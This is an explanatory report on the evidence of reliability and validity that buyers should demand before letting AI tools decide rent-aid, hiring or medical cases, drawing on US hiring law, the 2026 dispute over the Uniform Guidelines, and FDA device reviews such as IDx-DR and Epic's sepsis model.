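# What evidence of reliability should buyers demand before delegating consequential decisions to AI?

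## What a buyer needs to know before handing a decision to AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools now help decide who gets a job interview, a loan, a hospital bed or a welfare payment. Organisations have long used tests, scoring formulas and statistical models for such decisions, but most of those older tools did one job each. Many newer ones run on a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, which people can use for many tasks its developer never specified. An organisation that buys such a tool often employs nobody who could have built it. It has to rely on evidence from someone else, usually the vendor, and needs to know what that evidence should look like.

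A consequential decision is one that seriously affects someone's money, health, liberty, job or access to a service. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026 to replace the state's 2024 AI act, covers a similar range of decisions. It lists education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, including eligibility for benefits, but not criminal justice, where liberty is at stake. The law's duties start on 1 January 2027, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in May, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), that a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay them.

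In an invented example, a county office receives 20,000 applications a year for emergency rent aid, 12,000 from eligible households and 8,000 from ineligible ones. Staff wrongly deny 5% of the eligible applicants, or 600 households a year. A vendor offers the county an assistant that runs on a general-purpose model, reads each application with its documents, and answers "approve" or "deny". The vendor calls it "97% accurate". The county should judge the assistant against the staff's current record, which is called the comparator.

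### Degrees of delegation

How much evidence the county needs depends on how far it lets the assistant's output settle a case. At the low end, the assistant gives **advice**, and a caseworker reads both the file and the assistant's opinion before deciding. A **default recommendation** goes further, because the assistant's answer becomes the decision unless the caseworker changes it. Under **action with review**, the assistant issues decisions itself, and a caseworker checks all or a sample of them and can reverse them. Under **action without review**, the assistant sends its decision to the applicant, and nobody at the county looks at the case again unless the applicant appeals.

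Engineers have graded levels of automation for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank created for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five levels, from a user who directs every action to one who only watches and can shut the agent off. At the fourth level, the agent stops only for approvals, and the paper lists how to prevent "meaningless approvals" as an unsolved problem.

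That problem matters a good deal for the county, because AI can end up making decisions that officially belong to a caseworker. A caseworker with a long queue may accept every proposed denial, so that the AI's recommendations take effect without review. US federal agencies must take extra precautions where an AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or access to things like housing and employment. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), guidance on that rule from Scott Kupor, the director of the federal personnel office, says that an output can be a principal basis "even where a human formally approves the result". What counts is whether the official's own judgement of the record justified the decision. Written reasons that merely restate the AI's reasons do not show that it did.

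The Colorado General Assembly's definition of "meaningful human review" similarly requires a trained person who has authority to override the decision, considers the primary evidence, and does not default to the system's output. The law firm ZwillGen points out that California's rules exclude tools whose outputs get meaningful human review, while Colorado's act has no such blanket exclusion.

Research gives no general answer on whether the county's caseworkers would catch the assistant's mistakes. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that studies disagreed on whether domain experts rely too heavily on automated recommendations, even where the degree of automation was the same. The county would have to measure this among its own caseworkers, for instance by counting how often they overturn the assistant when it is wrong. Until then,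 it should probably ask for evidence as strong as it would want with no reviewer. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, illustrate why review matters with an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools) that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. Such an agent may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working on its own.

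### What "97% accurate" leaves open

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a tool gets right. If the vendor's figure holds for the county's applications, the assistant will get 19,400 of them right each year and 600 wrong. A wrong decision can either deny an eligible household or approve an ineligible one, and the county cares about these errors differently.

Two further measures keep these apart. Sensitivity here is the share of eligible applicants whom the assistant approves. Specificity is the share of ineligible applicants whom it denies. The same 600 errors are compatible with very different values of each:

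| How the 600 errors fall | Eligible households denied | Ineligible households approved | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong approvals | 0 | 600 (7.5%) | 100% | 92.5% |
| An even split | 300 (2.5%) | 300 (3.75%) | 97.5% | 96.25% |
| All wrong denials | 600 (5%) | 0 | 95% | 100% |

The staff's sensitivity is 95%. So on wrong denials the assistant might rescue all 600 households that the staff now turn away, or it might turn away just as many. Nobody can tell which from the vendor's figure, and so nobody can tell whether the assistant beats the staff. Nor is the top row plainly the best outcome. If the aid fund is fixed, 600 payments to ineligible households could leave eligible ones with nothing late in the year. To weigh that, the county also needs to know how many ineligible applicants its staff approve today. (If the vendor measured its 97% on a different mix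 of eligible and ineligible cases, even the ceiling of 600 wrong denials goes.)

A buyer should also check which outcome the tester treated as "positive", because switching it swaps sensitivity and specificity. Here, the positive outcome is eligibility. In a fraud detector, it is usually fraud, so specificity is the share of honest applicants the detector correctly clears.

The figure is also uncertain because the vendor can only have tested a sample. Suppose the assistant got 194 of 200 test applications right. The 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 94% to 99%. If the vendor repeated the test many times and computed a range this way each time, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true rate. Over a year at the county, accuracy between 94% and 99% would mean roughly 300 to 1,300 errors.

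An accuracy estimate can have a narrow interval and still measure the wrong thing. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that testers often confuse when they use a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for scoring models. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly those questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because the benchmark is only a sample from that population. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy may not reflect how well a model would handle the county's rent-aid applications, which may not resemble anything in the benchmark.

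### Reliability, validity and fitness for purpose

Reliability is how consistently a tool gives correct results across repeated runs, similar cases and time. It differs from average accuracy. Language models can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so an assistant that approves an applicant on Monday might have denied the same applicant on Tuesday.

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by running each task several times, taking the share of runs that succeed, *p*, and scoring the task as (2*p* − 1)². A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Suppose two assistants are each right 80% of the time. The first is always right on four-fifths of applications and always wrong on the rest, so it scores 1. The second gets each application right in four runs out of five, so it scores (0.6)², or 0.36. The county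 could use the first more easily, because it could learn which applications go wrong and keep those for its staff. But consistency is limited as evidence, because an assistant that denies the same eligible household every time also scores 1 on that application.

The Princeton group tested 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on open-ended office-style tasks and simulated airline customer service. Accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on the customer service tasks and barely at all on the open-ended ones. The models mostly coped with faults that the researchers injected into their software tools, but many gave different results when the researchers reworded the instructions. The newer models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But on the open-ended tasks, confidence had become no better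 at separating successes from failures, and a county would need that separation to send doubtful cases to a person. The study used only two benchmarks, and a well-built rent-aid assistant might be much more reliable, but the vendor would have to show that.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports using a score or output for a given decision. A tool can be accurate and reliable but lack validity because it measures the wrong thing. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of models that courts use to predict which defendants will reoffend. Developers often train these models on records of re-arrest. Police arrest some racial groups more than others even for crimes that the groups commit at similar rates, so a model that predicts re-arrest well may predict crime badly.

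The rent-aid vendor could make the same mistake by scoring the assistant against the county's own past decisions. "97% accurate" would then mean that the assistant agrees with the staff 97% of the time. An assistant that copied the staff perfectly would score 100% while still denying 600 eligible households a year. The county should ask who decided what the right answers were, and how.

Developers can sometimes show that a stand-in measure is reasonable. Coston and colleagues describe a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores the risk that a child will later be removed from home. Its evaluators found that the score also identified children at higher risk of later emergency visits or hospital stays for injury. This is some evidence that the score tracks harm to children and not just the agency's habits.

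A tool's intended use is a written statement of what it is for, who will use it and which population it will be used on. A tool is fit for purpose if it is good enough for that use. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) call fitness for intended use a helpful but incomplete definition of a working product, because some intended uses, such as detecting criminality from a face, are impossible. They also reject defining a working product as one that meets the vendor's own performance claims, since a product can meet its specification without solving the buyer's problem.

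A buyer particularly needs to know what kinds of cases an accuracy figure covers. In April 2025 the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, alleged that Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate, when independent testing found 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose content. If half the texts were AI-written, that is little better than tossing a coin. According to the complaint, the company had trained or tuned the underlying model only for academic writing. The FTC's final order bars Workado from making claims about its detectors' effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence.

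Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a tool meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it does what its intended use requires. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2002 guidance on medical software, as Medical Device Network quotes it, ties verification to the requirements of each phase of development and validation to "user needs and intended uses." Suppose the assistant's specification tells it to deny any application without a recent payslip. If it always does so, it passes verification. But if the county's rules let people who have just lost their jobs declare their income themselves, the assistant fails validation, and further testing against the specification won't reveal why.

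### The model and the system the buyer runs

The county would be buying a deployed system, which includes the model and its instructions, data sources, settings and user interface, as the county will run them. The vendor sells that system, but another company may have developed the model. The developer's benchmark scores describe the model, so they don't show whether the vendor's instructions state the county's eligibility rules correctly or whether the software can read a photographed lease.

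A single setting can change the results. Raji and colleagues describe a 2018 test in which the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's face recognition service to compare members of the US Congress with a database of mugshots. At the default setting, the service falsely matched 28 of them. Amazon replied that police should set a much stricter confidence threshold, but at least one police customer did not know it had to change the default. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) concluded more generally that some faults appear only in realistic use, so even an informative test of a model is not enough to support firm claims about the product.

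Medical device makers have long faced a similar problem with software they buy. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), which predates the quality rules in force since February 2026, notes that such software may have many capabilities when the manufacturer needs only a few. It holds the manufacturer responsible for ensuring that the software performs as intended in the chosen application, whatever the developer did. A general-purpose AI model is an extreme example of software with more capabilities than the buyer needs.

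The county would learn very little from a demonstration, because an assistant that is right 97% of the time will get through 20 applications without a mistake more than half the time. Inspecting the model doesn't help either. An official can read a points formula line by line, but a language model consists of billions of numbers, and the explanation it writes for a denial can be fluent and wrong. To spot a wrong denial, somebody has to work out the right answer independently, which is the work the county hoped to avoid.

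After a television investigation exposed cheating in English tests for foreign students, the company that ran the tests used voice recognition to look for people who had sat them on behalf of others. Raji and colleagues report that the company classed 58% of 58,459 tests as "invalid" and another 39% as "questionable". The British Home Office began cancelling visas even though it lacked the expertise to check these results and had not yet asked an outside expert. Experts later put the error rate between 1% and 30%. At those rates, between about 340 and 10,000 of the roughly 34,000 "invalid" results would be false accusations.

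Specialists have no settled method for evaluating AI that the county could adopt. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". In August 2026, NIST released a draft framework for organisations that want to build their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that the framework is meant as an alternative to one-size-fits-all testing.

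Four bodies of US practice developed to help buyers in other fields decide whether to trust tools they could not judge by looking, mostly tools with a single stated use. Each has its own warrant, the kind of reason that people in the field accept for trusting a tool. Enforcers of hiring law ask whether a test's scores relate to job performance. Medical device regulators ask whether a product is safe and effective for its stated use. Reviewers of bank credit models ask whether the model is sound and whether its predictions match what borrowers later do. Public purchasing officials ask whether a system meets the agency's requirements, and what the contract lets the agency do if it does not.

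## How hiring rules show that a test predicts the job

Employers bought tests they could not judge long before they bought AI. The Duke Power Company, an electricity firm, required workers to have a high-school education or pass a standardised intelligence test, which shut out black applicants more than white ones. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that this broke Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, because neither condition was "significantly related to successful job performance". The Court ruled that workers did not have to prove intent to discriminate, though lower courts had found none.

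Under disparate-impact liability, a neutral-looking rule that shuts out one protected group more than another can be illegal unless the employer shows that the rule relates to the job. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel calls *Griggs* a controversial reading of the statute, but accepts that Congress went along with that reading when it amended Title VII in 1991.

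In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), an employer tried to prove that its tests predicted job performance. Its study compared workers' test scores with ratings from their supervisors, but covered only experienced white workers. The people who would take the tests were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white, and the Court found the study inadequate. The Court also said that even if a test relates to the job, workers can challenge it by pointing to another that would serve the employer as well without a similar racial effect.

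Three years later, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies issued the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which set out what counts as adequate proof. The Guidelines apply to any measure an employer uses as a basis for an employment decision, from a written exam to a casual interview, so they also cover AI tools that screen résumés. Federal officials moved to withdraw them in 2026, but the Guidelines stay in force until that process ends.

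### When an employer has to produce evidence

Suppose the county from the rent-aid example buys an AI tool to screen résumés for caseworker jobs. The tool passes 100 of 200 men (50%) and 35 of 100 women (35%), so the women's rate is 70% of the men's. Under the four-fifths rule, federal enforcers generally treat a rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. To reach 80%, the tool would have had to pass at least 40 women.

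The rule is only a rough guide. If 6 of 12 men and 2 of 6 women had got through, the ratio would be even lower, at 67%, but one more successful woman would have made the two rates equal. Enforcers can disregard a difference based on such small numbers. They can also act on a ratio above 80% if the difference is both statistically and practically significant.

If a tool has an adverse impact, the county generally has to validate it, stop the impact or find some other legal justification. Without an adverse impact, the EEOC encourages validation but does not require it. A tool that picked résumés at random would let men and women through at about the same rate, so the county would not have to show that it worked. The agencies wrote the Guidelines to prevent discrimination, so a useless test can violate them only if it also shuts out one group more than another.

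Enforcers also usually look first at the whole hiring process. If the county's later interviews evened out the numbers of men and women, enforcers would not normally ask the county to validate the résumé tool separately. A vendor can therefore truthfully say that no regulator has objected to its product even if nobody has checked whether the product picks good workers.

### Three kinds of validity

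An employer that has to validate a test normally starts with a **job analysis**, a detailed statement of what people in the job do and which tasks matter most. For the county's caseworkers, the tasks might include reading leases and payslips, applying the eligibility rules, interviewing tenants and writing decisions. Without this analysis, the employer can't know what the test should predict. The EEOC then accepts three kinds of evidence that a test is valid.

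**Criterion-related validity** is statistical evidence that test scores are correlated with an important measure of job performance, called the criterion. The county could test applicants, hire some of them, and a year later compare the hires' scores with the share of their decisions that reviewers found wrong. It could get an answer sooner by testing its current caseworkers, but they have already learned the job, so their scores may not show how well the test works on newcomers. In either case, the county must keep the scores from anyone whose ratings it uses as the criterion. A supervisor who knows that a caseworker did well on the test may rate that person more generously, which would make the test seem to predict performance even if it doesn't.

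**Content validity** is evidence that a test is a representative sample of the job. The county could give candidates ten old applications, with names removed, and ask them to decide each one under the real rules. The more closely the exercise resembles the work, the stronger the evidence. This approach does not work for traits a tester has to infer, and the Guidelines list intelligence, personality, judgment and leadership as examples. A vendor whose software scores "leadership" from recorded interviews cannot defend those scores by pointing out that the questions were about work.

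**Construct validity** is evidence that a test measures an underlying characteristic and that the characteristic matters for the job. If the county wanted to test for conscientiousness, it would need to show that the test measures conscientiousness and that conscientious caseworkers do the job better. The first requirement also applies to AI benchmarks said to measure reasoning. The second normally takes a criterion-related study, so construct validity rarely saves work. In 1978 the agencies described establishing it as "an extensive and arduous effort" and said there was little research on its use in employment.

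The Guidelines also warn employers about results that depend too much on chance. A researcher who tries 40 tests that predict nothing should expect about two of them to look statistically significant. Chance also inflates results when a researcher chooses the question weights that best predict one group of workers' performance, then reports how well the weighted test predicts the performance of that same group. Large samples reduce this problem, and so does cross-validation, which means checking the weights on people whose data weren't used to set them. The warning matters more for machine-learning tools, because their developers may fit thousands or billions of weights, while a psychologist in 1978 fitted a few dozen.

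Evidence that supports one use of a test may not support another. If a study shows only that people below some score tend to fail at the job, an employer could use that score as a cutoff. But the employer may not be justified in ranking everyone above the cutoff, because the study may not show that a candidate with 90 points will do better than one with 80. Many AI hiring tools produce a ranked list, so a buyer should check whether the vendor tested the ranking.

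### Borrowing a vendor's evidence

The county probably cannot afford a study of its own, and might have too few caseworkers to run one. Section 1607.7 of the Guidelines lets it rely on research by another employer or by a test's publisher. Psychologists call this transporting validity evidence. Suppose a vendor offers a test for caseworkers, backed by a study of 500 insurance claims handlers. For a criterion-related study like this one, the EEOC sets three conditions:

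- The study must meet the ordinary technical standards and clearly show that the test is valid.
- Job analyses of both jobs must show that the claims handlers and the caseworkers do substantially the same major work.
- The study must have examined whether the test is fair to each racial, ethnic and sex group that makes up a significant part of the county's labour market. If it did not, and the county cannot feasibly run a fairness study itself, it may use the test until better evidence arrives.

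Even then, the county cannot use the study if some other difference is likely to affect validity significantly. Claims handlers and caseworkers both read documents and apply rules, so the vendor can argue that the study applies. But if caseworkers spend half their day interviewing tenants who are about to lose their homes, the jobs may be too different. The county would have to compare the jobs itself, since the vendor does not know what the county's caseworkers do. It would also have to record how its applicants compare with the people in the study, and whether it plans to use the test as the study did.

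The county stays legally responsible whatever the vendor promised. The Guidelines therefore advise employers to confirm before buying a test that the information needed to support its validity exists and that the vendor will provide it. If the only evidence is an unpublished study, the employer's file must normally contain the study or a detailed description of it. If the county buys from a vendor that calls its validation research confidential, it takes a legal risk on evidence it may never see.

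Section 1607.9, headed "No assumption of validity", is about what vendors often offer instead. "Under no circumstances" will enforcers accept the reputation of a test, its author or its publisher in place of evidence. They also reject:

- the test's name or descriptive labels
- promotional literature of any kind
- figures on how often employers use it
- testimonials and credentials from sellers, users or consultants
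- anecdotes about how well it has worked.

Much of an ordinary sales presentation is on that list. "97% accurate" in a brochure is promotional literature, and "400 counties already use it" is a figure on usage. Even if true, neither statement shows that the test predicts performance in this job, though popularity may be weak evidence that a product is not terrible. Supervision by a qualified professional doesn't replace evidence either, although enforcers give some credit for careful development and a thorough job analysis.

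Two other provisions could help a buyer with little expertise. Employers may run a study together, and each can rely on the result unless its own circumstances are likely to change it. A group of small counties could find enough caseworkers for a study this way. An employer may also keep using a test with incomplete evidence if it already has substantial evidence and has started a study to supply the rest. If that study fails to show validity, the employer cannot use the interim permission as a defence.

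### How well a hiring test has to predict

The correlation between test scores and job performance is 1 if the scores predict performance perfectly, 0 if they don't help predict it, and negative if high scorers tend to do worse. The EEOC sets no minimum correlation. It generally treats a test as related to performance if the correlation is statistically significant at the 0.05 level, which means a test unrelated to performance would produce a correlation that strong at most one time in twenty.

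That is a low bar, because significance depends on the number of people studied as well as on how well the test predicts. With about 1,540 employees, a correlation of only 0.05 would be significant. An employer that used such a test to hire the top-scoring half of its applicants would raise the share of above-average performers among its hires from 50% to about 52%. The Guidelines call for close review when an employer relies on a low correlation from a large study and the test has a large adverse impact.

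Real selection methods do better than this, but not hugely. *The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2025), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, the professional body for psychologists who study work, cites a 2022 review by Paul Sackett and three colleagues that re-examined decades of pooled research. Employers see the job performance only of people they hired, who tend to have scored well, so a test usually looks weaker than it would across all applicants. Earlier researchers had raised their estimates to compensate. Sackett's group concluded that they had often raised them too far, and lowered many of them.

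The table gives three of the revised correlations. The last column shows what each would mean for an employer that hires the top half of its applicants. "Above average" means better than half of all applicants.

| Selection method | Correlation with job performance | Above-average performers among those hired |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing lots | 0 | 50% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.31 | 60% |
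| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers in the same way. If scores and performance follow a joint bell curve with correlation *r*, the share in the last column is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, with the angle in radians. For *r* = 0.42, this is ½ + 0.433/π ≈ 0.638, or about 64%.

So if 200 people apply for 100 posts, structured interviews will select about 64 of the 100 above-average workers and turn away about 36. Drawing lots would select about 50. For 97 of the 100 hires to be above average, the correlation would have to be about 0.996, far higher than any known hiring method achieves.

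SIOP cites the same review to support its claim that well-designed selection can raise productivity by 20–50%. A correlation alone can't produce that figure, because the gain also depends on how selective an employer can be and how much its workers' output varies. Still, employers who use structured interviews get about 14 more good workers in every 100 hires than they would by drawing lots, and about 8 more than they would with unstructured interviews.

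Employers can accept such a weak predictor for two reasons. First, with 200 applicants for 100 posts, half the applicants will miss out whatever the employer does, so a method only has to choose better than the alternative. Second, employers can keep checking the people they hire after the interview. New employees usually have a probationary period, which the Guidelines also count as a selection procedure, and supervisors can train, move or dismiss people who do badly. Nobody makes a similar check on the 36 good candidates who were turned away. They miss out on jobs because of the method's mistakes, and the employer rarely finds out who they were.

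These reasons mostly don't apply to the county's rent-aid decisions. Each household either meets the eligibility rules or doesn't, and the county doesn't need to turn away an eligible one unless the money runs out. No supervisor follows a denied family for six months to check whether the denial was right. If the assistant approved only 64% of eligible households, it would wrongly deny 4,320 of the 12,000 each year, while the current staff wrongly deny 600. A predictor that weak might help the county choose which files to read first, but it could not justify letting the assistant decide them.

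### The dispute of 2026

In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the employment commission that the Guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional. It called their validation requirement "onerous". Not counting the technical standards, it found 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. It also argued that the exemption for tests without adverse impact does little to help employers, because they often cannot know whether they are exempt until they have analysed their results by race and sex.

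These complaints are partly justified, because few small employers could produce a criterion-related study without hiring a psychologist. But the agencies let employers with 100 or fewer employees keep much simpler records, and generally do not require small users to study fairness.

The constitutional argument is that fear of lawsuits pushes employers into making decisions by race. The Justice Department's lawyers cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled that this violated Title VII.

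Much of the legal dispute is about Title VII's requirement that an employer show that a practice with a disparate impact is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The Office of Legal Counsel reads "necessity" as requiring only that the practice be a reasonable way of serving a valid purpose. It concludes that selection procedures such as aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are "presumptively job-related", and that only practices with no plausible connection to the job can create liability.

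That is nearly the opposite of section 1607.9, which forbids assuming that a test is valid. The presumption determines who has to prove what in a lawsuit, so it doesn't help a buyer judge whether a given product works. An employer could win with a test that picks workers no better than chance.

In December 2025, after an executive order raised the prospect of rescinding the Guidelines, SIOP said it "strongly opposes" dropping them and wants a modernised replacement if the government goes ahead. It argues that without a shared framework, "merit" can come to mean whatever an individual manager believes it to be. SIOP has an interest in the outcome because psychologists in the field carry out validation studies, but its point about merit does not depend on that.

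In a 1 July reply, a group of former commission officials called the legal opinion "legally flawed", according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They argued that since 1964 Title VII has also covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, whatever the employer's motive. They also objected that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined. They worried that employers would feel free to use AI screening tools that nobody had validated against the job.

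On 31 July, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which writes hiring rules for the federal civil service, followed the legal opinion by issuing an interim rule. The rule removed references to the Guidelines from OPM's regulations but kept the requirements that hiring practices be job-related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis. A federal agency that buys a hiring test therefore still has to know what the job involves and how the test relates to it, but OPM's regulations no longer refer it to the Guidelines for what counts as a sufficient study. OPM took comments for 60 days before deciding whether to revise, withdraw or finalise the rule.

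Canada's federal civil service also hires on merit, and the Public Service Employment Act requires anyone appointed on merit to meet the essential qualifications for the work. Since July 2023, the Act has also required officials to evaluate an assessment method for biases and barriers before they use it, and to make reasonable efforts to remove or reduce any they find. The four-fifths rule, by contrast, can reveal a problem only after there are results from real applicants. However, the Act does not require a study of whether scores predict performance.

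The employment commission has split its own withdrawal of the Guidelines in two. According to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026), it listed the interpretive parts at the final-rule stage and expected to propose separately in July that employers no longer have to keep the related records. In the latest reported step, a proposal to rescind the commission's decades-old hiring guidelines had gone to the White House for review by October, according to *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* from the legal news service Law360.

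Seyfarth notes that the existing requirements remain in effect until the commission completes its rulemaking. Disparate-impact liability would remain even without the Guidelines, because Congress put it in the statute and an agency cannot repeal it. Husch Blackwell says that the Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts, and that rejected applicants and state agencies can still sue. An employer that stopped validating its tests in 2026 might face no federal enforcement but still have to defend those tests in court.

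## How medical device regulators decide that software is safe and effective

A company that wants to sell software for diagnosing or treating patients usually has to satisfy the FDA first, whereas an employer can use a hiring test for years without anyone asking whether it picks good workers. US law requires "reasonable assurance" that a medical device is safe and effective. Roughly, a device is safe if its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as directed. It is effective if it produces clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it targets.

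FDA reviewers judge whether software is safe and effective for the company's stated intended use. Suppose a program finds suspicious spots on mammograms. The company could sell the same program to help radiologists decide which scans to read first, or to tell women that they don't have cancer. If the program misses a tumour in the first case, a radiologist still reads the scan, but later than ideal. In the second case nobody reads it, so the company would need much stronger evidence for that use.

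This method needs a clear intended use to work with. In the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a background paper for its advisers, agency staff warned that they may struggle to classify a generative AI device by risk if its intended use is poorly defined. (Generative AI produces new text, images or other content, and includes large language models.)

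Much health software also falls outside the FDA's authority. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists the kinds that Congress has excluded, including administrative tools, patient records and wellness apps. Congress also excluded some software that recommends treatments to health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for the recommendation. A hospital can therefore lawfully buy a tool that affects patients' care and that no regulator has examined.

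### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). A company that needs the agency's permission to sell generally takes one of three routes:

| Route | Usual devices | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | Moderate risk, similar to a device already on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier one, called the predicate |
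| De Novo request | Low or moderate risk, with no predicate | The device is safe and effective under rules that the FDA writes for the new device type |
| Premarket approval | High risk | The device is safe and effective on its own evidence, including clinical evidence |

By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 devices with an AI component, most of them through the 510(k) route. In this route, a company compares its device with an earlier one, called the predicate, on intended use, technology and performance, and often needs no study on patients. How much a buyer learns from this comparison depends on the evidence behind the predicate, which the FDA may itself have cleared by comparison with an even older device.

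A device that enters the market through De Novo can serve as a predicate for later ones. The FDA also sets special controls that every later device of that type must meet. These can require clinical data, as they did for the first AI system the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor.

### The trial of IDx-DR

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and cause blindness. Doctors can often prevent this if they find the damage early, but many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye exam. The IDx-DR software examines photographs of the retina taken in an ordinary doctor's office and either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. No clinician has to interpret the photographs, so a false negative may go unnoticed for a year.

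The company froze the software before running a trial at ten US primary care sites. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy (the name for this damage). Clinic staff with no experience of eye imaging took the photographs after four hours of training. Graders at an independent reading centre in Wisconsin determined the right answers from wider photographs and retinal scans that certified photographers had taken of the same patients. Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, published the results with colleagues in 2018.

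Before seeing the results, the researchers set thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. They had complete results for 819 people, of whom 198 had more than mild retinopathy. IDx-DR caught 173 of the 198, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. The researchers had recruited extra high-risk patients, and adjusting for this gave a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The FDA authorised the device in April 2018.

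The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so although the estimate passed the 85% threshold, the true figure could be somewhat below it. The accuracy figures also leave out the 81 people without complete results, including anyone whose eyes the staff could not photograph well enough.

Of the 238 people whom IDx-DR flagged, 173 (73%) had the disease. That share would be lower in a clinic where the disease was less common, even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. If 100 of every 1,000 patients had the disease, IDx-DR would correctly flag about 87 of them and wrongly flag about 95 of the other 900, so more than half the referrals to specialists would be unnecessary.

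The equivalent for the county would be to have its own caseworkers test the final version of the rent-aid assistant on new applications. Independent experts would decide the right answers, and the vendor would commit to a pass mark before the test.

Even this trial measured accuracy rather than health, and a correct referral helps only if the patient goes to the specialist. A randomised trial that Wolf and colleagues published in 2024 supplied part of the missing evidence. In it, 164 young people with diabetes got either an AI eye exam at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the first group completed an exam, compared with 22% of the second group. This large benefit came mostly from convenience, which accuracy figures don't measure.

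### How many authorised devices have evidence like this

In a prospective study, researchers plan the test before collecting new cases. A retrospective study uses old records, such as stored scans with known diagnoses. Retrospective studies are quicker and cheaper, but researchers can choose the cases after the fact, and they don't learn what happens when a busy nurse uses the tool.

Few authorised AI devices have public evidence from prospective studies. Windecker and colleagues (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025) reviewed the FDA's public documents for 903 devices. They found a clinical performance study for 505 (56%) and, for another 218, a statement that none had been done. Only 41 devices had a prospective study and 12 a randomised one, together at most about 6% of the total. Lin and colleagues (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) examined 691 devices and found randomised trial data in the summaries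 of six. Nearly half the summaries did not give a study design.

Both teams worked from public summaries, and companies may have submitted studies to the FDA that the summaries leave out. Not every device needs a trial like IDx-DR's. If software measures the volume of a heart chamber and a cardiologist checks the outline, a test on stored scans may be enough. Still, a hospital should not assume that "FDA-cleared" means anyone has tested the product on new patients. It should look up the regulatory route, the intended use and the study, if there is one.

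### A sepsis alarm that spread without review

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics quickly. Epic Systems, the largest US supplier of hospital record software, added a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model although the FDA had not reviewed it.

In a 2021 study, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at their own institution. They measured its area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

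Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert threshold the team examined, the model missed 67% of these cases, even though it flagged 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so clinicians would need to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. The most informative result is probably that the model flagged 183 sepsis patients whom clinicians had not treated promptly, or 7% of all sepsis cases. In most of the other cases the model caught, the staff were already acting.

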